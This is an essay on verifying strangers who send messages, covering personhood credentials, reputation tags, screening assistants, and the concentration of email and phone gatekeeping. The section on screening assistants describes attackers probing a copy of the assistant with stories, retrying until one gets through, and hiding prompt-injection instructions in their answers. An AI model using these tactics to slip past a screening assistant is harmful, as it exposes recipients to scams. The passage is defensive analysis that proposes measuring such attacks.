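A personhood credential lets someone prove that she is a real person without giving her name. Adler and colleagues set two requirements for such a system: an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can use it to connect her activity on different services.

The issuer first checks that the stranger is a real person and has not already received a credential. The check relies on something she did offline, such as visiting in person or applying for a passport. Her phone then stores the credential. When she joins a messaging service, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The service identifies her by a pseudonym unique to that service. If it bans her, she can't use the same credential to open another account there.

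Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single one has too much power. A person could then hold a few credentials, but not thousands. If the messaging service allows one account for each credential, the limit on an operator is:

strangers reached per day ≤ people × credentials per person × strangers allowed per account

If each person has three credentials and each account can write to ten strangers a day, one person can write to 30 strangers a day. An operator who wants to reach a million strangers a day would need the credentials of more than 33,000 people. Someone who writes to only a few strangers pays nothing, so the limit, unlike a price, does not favour senders with the most to gain.

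A credential does not show that its holder is honest or that she is the one typing. She can let an AI write every message, or sell or lend her account. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people would verify accounts and hand them over to AI, much as some now solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each. The limit therefore turns back into a price:

price per message = rent for an account ÷ messages allowed

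If an operator can rent an account for $1 a day and use it to write to ten strangers daily, each message costs ten cents, which would stop few fraudsters. To raise the price to $1, the service would have to limit each account to one stranger a day, which would be a nuisance for many honest people.

Issuers can discourage renting by requiring people to renew their credentials often. Ford would have tokens expire at the next public event, so buyers would have to keep finding new sellers. A service can also look for accounts that are active at all hours. Sellers risk losing their own access to the service if a buyer misbehaves.

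Adler and colleagues accept that someone could have an AI run a romance scam from one verified dating profile, but they argue that this will catch fewer victims than using many profiles. This seems right for scams that begin with messages to large numbers of strangers, as romance-baiting usually does. Limiting a scammer to one profile helps less when the scammer has already picked a target.

The largest commercial effort is World, whose Orb device scans people's irises. Its foundation raised $52 million in July 2026 to expand the use of its World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). By October, people in more than 150 countries could download its identity app, but they still had to visit an Orb to get its "proof of human" (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than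 150 Countries*). That month World also launched tools for banks and for checking AI agents that act on someone's behalf (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Downloads are weak evidence of how many people hold the credential, and weaker evidence of whether it prevents deception.

Services would also shut out honest people if they required credentials before enough people had them. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of about 850 million people who have no official identification, and a credential based on identity documents would exclude them.

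### Putting a reputation at stake

A sender can also risk his reputation instead of his money. Microsoft Research's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* proposes that senders declare themselves accountable for messages they choose by attaching a tag that shows their reputation. In one example, a man who says he is a distant relative planning a family reunion texts a tag showing a "medium" reputation before he calls. When he asks intrusive questions about the family, the recipient hangs up and uses the tag to report him.

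*Sandi* (Durak, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system in detail. A central server keeps a score for each sender and issues a tag for each new correspondent. The recipient sees a rough version of the score and can report the sender once per tag, without opening an account. At the end of each period, perhaps a day or a week, the server lowers the scores of reported senders. It hides the exact number of reports so that a sender can't easily work out who complained. Scores recover over time unless a sender gets too many reports in one period.

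A tag resembles a deposit, but the sender risks reputation instead of money, so a poor stranger can use one as easily as a rich one. Senders would use tags because recipients might read tagged messages first. Mass mailings could go untagged, and recipients' software could give them lower priority.

Durak and colleagues prove that a rational sender will avoid getting too many reports in a period until he decides to leave the system. But a fraudster may plan to leave from the start. He could behave well for months, then send thousands of tagged messages in one day. The tags would all show a high reputation because the server would not yet have counted the reports. A limit on tags per day would reduce the damage.

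He could then open a new account and start again. The researchers assume that some other check, such as proof of identity, limits each sender to a few accounts. A personhood credential could do this, but a new account would still need time to build a reputation, so an honest newcomer's first messages would carry little weight. Rivals could also damage an honest sender's reputation by reporting every tag he sends them. As with deposits, recipients will not report a persuader they like.

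Microsoft Research also cautions that people may take a warning system as a promise of safety. Many web users made this mistake with the padlock symbol, which showed that a connection was secure but not that the site was trustworthy.

### Assistants that question strangers

A screening assistant asks a stranger what he wants before the recipient hears from him, as some phones already do with unknown callers. Answering takes an honest stranger a minute or two and is free. But conversational agents are good at answering questions, so they can try to persuade the assistant too.

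Tests of this are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from software that judges finished messages. Such software did well on phishing emails in an experiment by Heiding and colleagues but missed the romance-baiting dialogues in tests by Gressel and colleagues. An assistant may therefore catch a caller who demands a password but let through one who seems to want only a chat.

If millions of phones run the same assistant, an attacker can also buy one and test stories on it until one works. Even without testing, he can keep trying. Suppose the assistant wrongly admits 5 per cent of his attempts, and he calls from 20 different numbers with a different story each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. He may also try to confuse the assistant by hiding instructions in his answers, which is known as prompt injection.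 Researchers could measure how well these attacks work by having agents and honest callers try to get past the same assistants, and counting how many of each succeed.

The assistant would be harder to fool if it asked callers for something it could check, so that it didn't have to decide whether they sound honest. For example, a caller who says he is from a clinic could leave a reference number for a call-back, and a builder looking for work could leave a deposit.

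An anonymous source who wants to reach a journalist has fewer options, because a call-back or a payment could reveal who she is. A personhood credential might suit her best, since it shows only that she is a real person. But she would have to believe that nobody could trace it to her, and Adler and colleagues warn that people who fear being traced may stay silent.

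## Who controls the gate?

People who edit their own contact lists decide which strangers can reach them. Most other sender checks leave that decision to a company, a regulator or a community. The senders these gatekeepers turn away are often not their customers, and the recipient may never learn that anyone tried to write.

### How few companies handle email

Any organisation can run its own mail server, but fewer now do. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) looked at the million most popular domains. Of those that received email, 44.6 per cent had their own server in 2016, compared with 22.4 per cent in July 2026. The earlier figure comes from a somewhat different list of domains, but *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) points the same way. It found that a handful of companies became more dominant over four years.

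Google and Microsoft now receive mail for 38.6 per cent of Berezin's domains, and the next largest named company for 1.9 per cent. Other measures give Google and Microsoft a smaller share. Rob (2026), in *State of Email DNS 2026*, counted 30.3 million domains, many probably owned by small businesses that get email from their web host. Toorop, in *Who is "really" running email?*, counted how often users of a public DNS service looked up each company's mail servers. The vendor DMARCguard (2026) counted the companies that domain owners authorise to send their mail.

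| Measure | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Popular domains that receive mail (Berezin) | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| 30.3 million domains of all kinds (Rob) | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Lookups of mail servers (Toorop) | 11.1% | 14.6% |
| SPF records that list the company (DMARCguard) | 13.6% | 19.6% |

Counting domains understates the power of the largest providers, because gmail.com is one domain however many people use it. Gmail serves three-quarters of American email users, according to IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*.

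Microsoft also relays a lot of mail to other companies. In *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, Li, Lu and colleagues traced 105 million emails that had passed through intermediate servers before reaching a Chinese provider's customers in 2024. Microsoft's outlook.com handled 66.4 per cent of them. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of each company's market share, was 40 per cent, and the researchers treat anything above 25 per cent as high. The sample leaves out emails that went straight from sender to recipient, so the results do not apply to email as a whole.

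Attackers can exploit the trust placed in such a large carrier. In a campaign that began in January 2024, they sent an average of three million phishing emails a day through Microsoft's servers. Another company's servers received the emails next and accepted them because they came from Microsoft.

### What a small mail server is up against

Suppose a translator runs her own mail server and sends about 50 emails a day. She can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC without anyone's permission, because they are open standards, and her signature is as valid as Google's. But she has to keep up with a lot of technical detail. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of standards documents on email and its security grew from under 100 to nearly 500 in two decades.

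Her larger problem is reputation. Each big provider privately scores domains and networks, and she can't inspect the scores or do much to change them. If other customers of her hosting company send spam, a provider may also lower her score or block part of the company's network, including her server.

*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) helps to separate the effects of authentication and reputation. It examined spam that senders had relayed through other people's home internet connections, and the reasons that receiving servers gave for refusing it:

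| Reason for refusal | Share of failed deliveries |
|---|---|
| The content triggered a spam filter | 69.49% |
| The network address was on a blocklist | 30.19% |
| The message failed authentication | 0.31% |

Blocklists therefore stopped about 100 times as many of these messages as authentication did. The messages were spam, so refusing them was mostly right, but the same blocklists would also have stopped an honest sender at the same address. Authentication may account for more refusals now that Google enforces its rules more strictly.

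The translator also has no bargaining power. If Gmail refuses her mail, she may lose touch with most of her American clients, while Google loses 50 messages a day.

It is harder to say how often this happens to honest senders. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the barriers facing small senders as significant and often opaque. In a Mailgun survey that IBM cites, 48 per cent of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam folders, but some may have been sending unwanted mail. The decline in self-run servers doesn't show that delivery problems drove people away either, since paying Google or Microsoft is also less work. Users have also benefited, because major providers now let through much less spam than in the mid-2000s.

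### Who may sign a phone call

American phone companies need permission to sign calls, and three kinds of organisation control it. STI-GA, which the phone industry runs, sets the rules. The sole policy administrator, a company called iconectiv, applies them and gives each approved phone company a token. The phone company shows this token to a certification authority to get the certificate it needs to sign calls. Certificates expire, so the phone company must keep a valid token to get new ones.

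The FCC counted 11 approved certification authorities in April 2026. There were 15 in 2025 before one closed, and no new applicant passed review that year. Phone companies can choose among these authorities, but if iconectiv revokes a company's token, none of them can issue it a new certificate. Competition among the authorities therefore does little to limit iconectiv's power as administrator.

The administrator in turn depends on the FCC. During the 2025 federal government shutdown, the FCC databases that iconectiv uses to vet applicants were offline or out of date, so new phone companies had to wait for the government to reopen.

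Established companies have a large say in the rules for newcomers. STI-GA's board members come from the industry, including a chair from the cable company Charter and a vice-chair from Microsoft. In August 2025 it published a conflict-of-interest policy that covers cases where the administrator shares owners or managers with the companies it approves.

The fees are unlikely to keep many companies out, since the smallest pay $450 and the largest $97,500. Old circuits that strip signatures from calls are a bigger disadvantage for small companies. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance point out that small companies' calls cross these circuits more often, so these companies can't offer customers the same protection as the largest carriers, even if they sign every call.

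### How phone companies lose their place

A phone company also needs an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Without one, other phone companies are not allowed to accept its calls, which would put most companies out of business. Losing the token is less severe, but the company can no longer sign its own calls as the rules require.

In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries that broke its rules. STI-GA checked them against its own list and found 52 companies that might lose their tokens. By the end of 2025, only seven had faced revocation. Some companies had quickly filed new, compliant entries. Others may have had a second entry under the name of an affiliate or owner, which STI-GA links to the industry's frequent mergers. STI-GA does not accuse them of evasion, but a scammer could use a second entry in the same way to keep operating after a ban.

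Many more companies lost their tokens over paperwork. The administrator revoked 99 for unpaid fees and 99 for missing data that it needed to set the fees. Forty companies in the first group and 20 in the second got their tokens back. STI-GA's report mentions no revocation for giving calls false grades. A fraudulent company that pays on time may therefore be less likely to lose its token than an honest but disorganised small one. The FCC has proposed stronger oversight by STI-GA, which could correct this but would also make STI-GA's decisions matter more.

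A gate built to stop fraud can also serve other purposes. Phillips reports that the FCC barred several Chinese firms from direct access to American numbers in November 2026 to prevent cyber espionage as well as scam calls.

### Identity checks for every phone customer

The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks whether phone companies should have to identify every new or renewing customer before providing service. They would collect a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and another phone number, check supporting documents, and keep the records for four years after the customer left. High-volume customers would also have to explain what they wanted the service for.

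The FCC compares the rule with the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. It expects the rule to deter some scammers and help investigators find others. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said some phone companies "do the bare minimum" to check callers, according to CyberScoop.

The New Hampshire calls support his point, because Lingo gave them an A-level attestation on its customer's word. The FCC also proposes a base fine of $2,500 per call when a company fails in its duty to know its customers. For the 3,978 calls Lingo signed, the fine would be about $9.9 million. Lingo paid $1 million.

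CDT and EPIC's *FNPRM on Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026), a letter signed by 18 organisations, argues that the identity rule would endanger people who need to call anonymously. A woman fleeing an abusive partner would have to create a record that could lead him to her. Homeless people, foster children and others without the right documents might be unable to get a phone. The records would also attract thieves. A breach at T-Mobile in 2021 exposed the Social Security and driver's licence numbers of about 77 million people.

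Sood (2026) reports in *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* that groups supporting abuse survivors have raised similar concerns. Toohey (2026) reports in *The FCC wants to make burner phones illegal* that Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the FCC's plan to phone registration in authoritarian countries.

If the rule applied to everyone, nobody could lawfully get phone service without the phone company knowing who they were. A whistleblower could still hide her number from the person she calls, but her employer might get the company's records through a lawsuit, or a government might demand them.

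The benefits are also uncertain. The letter argues that the most harmful scammers already use stolen identities and foreign intermediaries. TransNexus' *Flood of comments received for FCC's proposed KYC rules* (2026) argues that a phone company can't legitimately give an A without strong customer checks. But it adds that a few companies seem intent on carrying bad calls whatever the rules are, so stricter checks might do more to help punish those companies than to stop them.

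Large fines could make honest phone companies too cautious. A prepaid customer who pays $25 a month would take more than eight years to bring in $2,500. A company that fears even one fine may turn away anyone whose documents look unusual.

A better rule would probably require more proof of identity from customers who make more calls, an option the FCC raises. Someone who makes a few calls a day could stay anonymous, while a business that wants to make thousands would have to prove who it is. An operator could try to get around this with a "SIM box", a device that holds many SIM cards. With 1,000 anonymous cards making 20 calls a day each, conversational agents could still call 20,000 people a day. The rule would also have to limit bulk purchases of SIM cards. The FCC had not announced a final decision by early December 2026.

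### Default settings and proof of personhood

Apple and Google supply the software on nearly all smartphones, so their default settings affect a great many callers. *FCC Rolls Out New Tools to Help Americans Block Robocalls* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FCC published guides on how to use the blocking tools on iPhones and Android phones.

Apple's filter for texts from strangers is off by default for most people. If 90 of every 100 owners never change the setting and the other ten always choose "on", making "on" the default would raise the number of filtered phones from ten to 100 without anyone changing their mind about strangers. Apple also decides which texts are urgent enough to bypass the filter. Its decisions bind clinics and political campaigns as well as the scammers it is trying to stop.

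Issuers of personhood credentials could become just as powerful if many services required a credential. Someone who was refused by the only issuer, or who lived far from the nearest Orb, might be unable to write to strangers on any of those services. Adler and colleagues want competing issuers, which would reduce this risk. But each service would choose which issuers to accept, so a large service could give a single issuer most of the power again.

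### Who can appeal?

To challenge a decision, a sender needs to know that someone made it, why, and whom to ask. A phone company that loses its token over an unpaid fee knows all three. It can pay the fee and have its token back within about five business days.

Email senders often know much less. OutVoice, a company with four employees, found that its emails were going to spam, some with phishing warnings. IBM reports that the company's representative, Diao, knew of no remedy except filling out a Google form, which he likened to "screaming into the void". This is one company's account, and Google may have had a reason to distrust OutVoice's mail.

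Mail providers have only weak incentives to offer good appeals. Their customers are the recipients, who would have to complain about messages they have never seen. Senders know that something is wrong but usually have no contract with the provider. Automatic notices would help, but they would also help spammers learn which messages get through.

People who need to stay anonymous are in the worst position. An abuse survivor whose phone company rejects her documents can't easily explain the missing address without revealing what she is trying to hide. A dissident may not want to appeal to a company that has to obey his government. An appeals process could let a lawyer, a shelter or a press-freedom group vouch for such people without passing on their names, though a swindler might try to deceive those groups.

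### Do decentralised schemes avoid gatekeepers?

Email is decentralised, since nobody owns it and anyone may run a server. It became concentrated anyway, partly because fighting abuse favours large companies. A provider that handles a billion messages can spot a new spam campaign sooner than one that handles a thousand. *Agentic AI* adds that any operator could once join the main anti-spam coordination bodies, but today's security networks require scale and industry contacts.

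Webs of trust can depend on the same companies. *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016) found that Google's and Microsoft's mail services were the most common hosts for email addresses in PGP's web of trust. Either company could refuse to deliver a member's mail, though it could not forge her signature. The web also relied on shared key servers, which attackers exploited in 2019.

Other schemes concentrate power in certain members. In Advogato, whoever chose the seed members decided where trust began, and members near the seed could admit many more people than members further away.

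SybilLimit has no seed, but well-connected members matter more than others. An attacker who takes over an account with 1,000 links can get in about 10,000 false identities at the simulated rate, compared with about 300 for an account with 30. A limit on links would reduce this difference, but it would also restrict people who really do know many others.

Popularity could also create gatekeepers among open-source projects. An index that gives more weight to vouches from popular projects lets their maintainers influence who may contribute elsewhere, even if they never asked for that power. Decentralised schemes make it easier to leave, since a project can ignore the index and keep its own list, but leaving has less effect if everyone else relies on the index.

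### Which safeguards would limit this power?

Open standards let newcomers take part without buying one company's product. For this reason, INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance want verified caller names to use an open extension of STIR/SHAKEN instead of several incompatible commercial systems. But an open standard doesn't oblige anyone to accept a message, even one with a valid signature like the translator's.

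Having several issuers helps only if they can decide independently. The 11 certification authorities can't overrule iconectiv, the policy administrator, so a second policy administrator would help a wrongly excluded phone company more than another certification authority would. But swindlers would then apply to the more lenient of the two administrators.

Honest senders can learn what to fix from published criteria, but detailed criteria also help spammers, who already switch networks to escape bad reputations. Providers could publish general rules and give the specific reason for a refusal only to the verified owner of the domain. Owners already learn about authentication failures from DMARC reports, and the translator could learn from a similar report that her network address was on a blocklist. A spammer with his own domain could read such reports too, so providers would have to leave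 out details of the content filter.

Portable reputation would let a sender with a good record at one provider use it at another. Domain names make this partly possible, because the translator can keep hers when she changes hosting companies. But she can't show Microsoft her record with Google, and *Agentic AI* notes that European privacy law restricts how services share such data. Sharing would also spread one provider's mistakes to others.

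The phone industry faces a similar choice. The Cloud Communications Alliance suggested letting phone companies rely on identity checks that another company had already made. The FCC declined for now because it thought this could create a loophole. Relying on earlier checks would, however, reduce the number of companies holding copies of each customer's documents.

The most useful safeguard for senders wrongly refused by a gatekeeper is probably an appeal with a stated reason, a deadline and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. Large providers could afford to offer this to domains that pass authentication and send little mail. Spammers could flood a provider with appeals from thousands of new domains, so it might ask for a small deposit and return it if the appeal was made in good faith. A sender who can't pay the deposit or give a name would still need someone to appeal for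 her.
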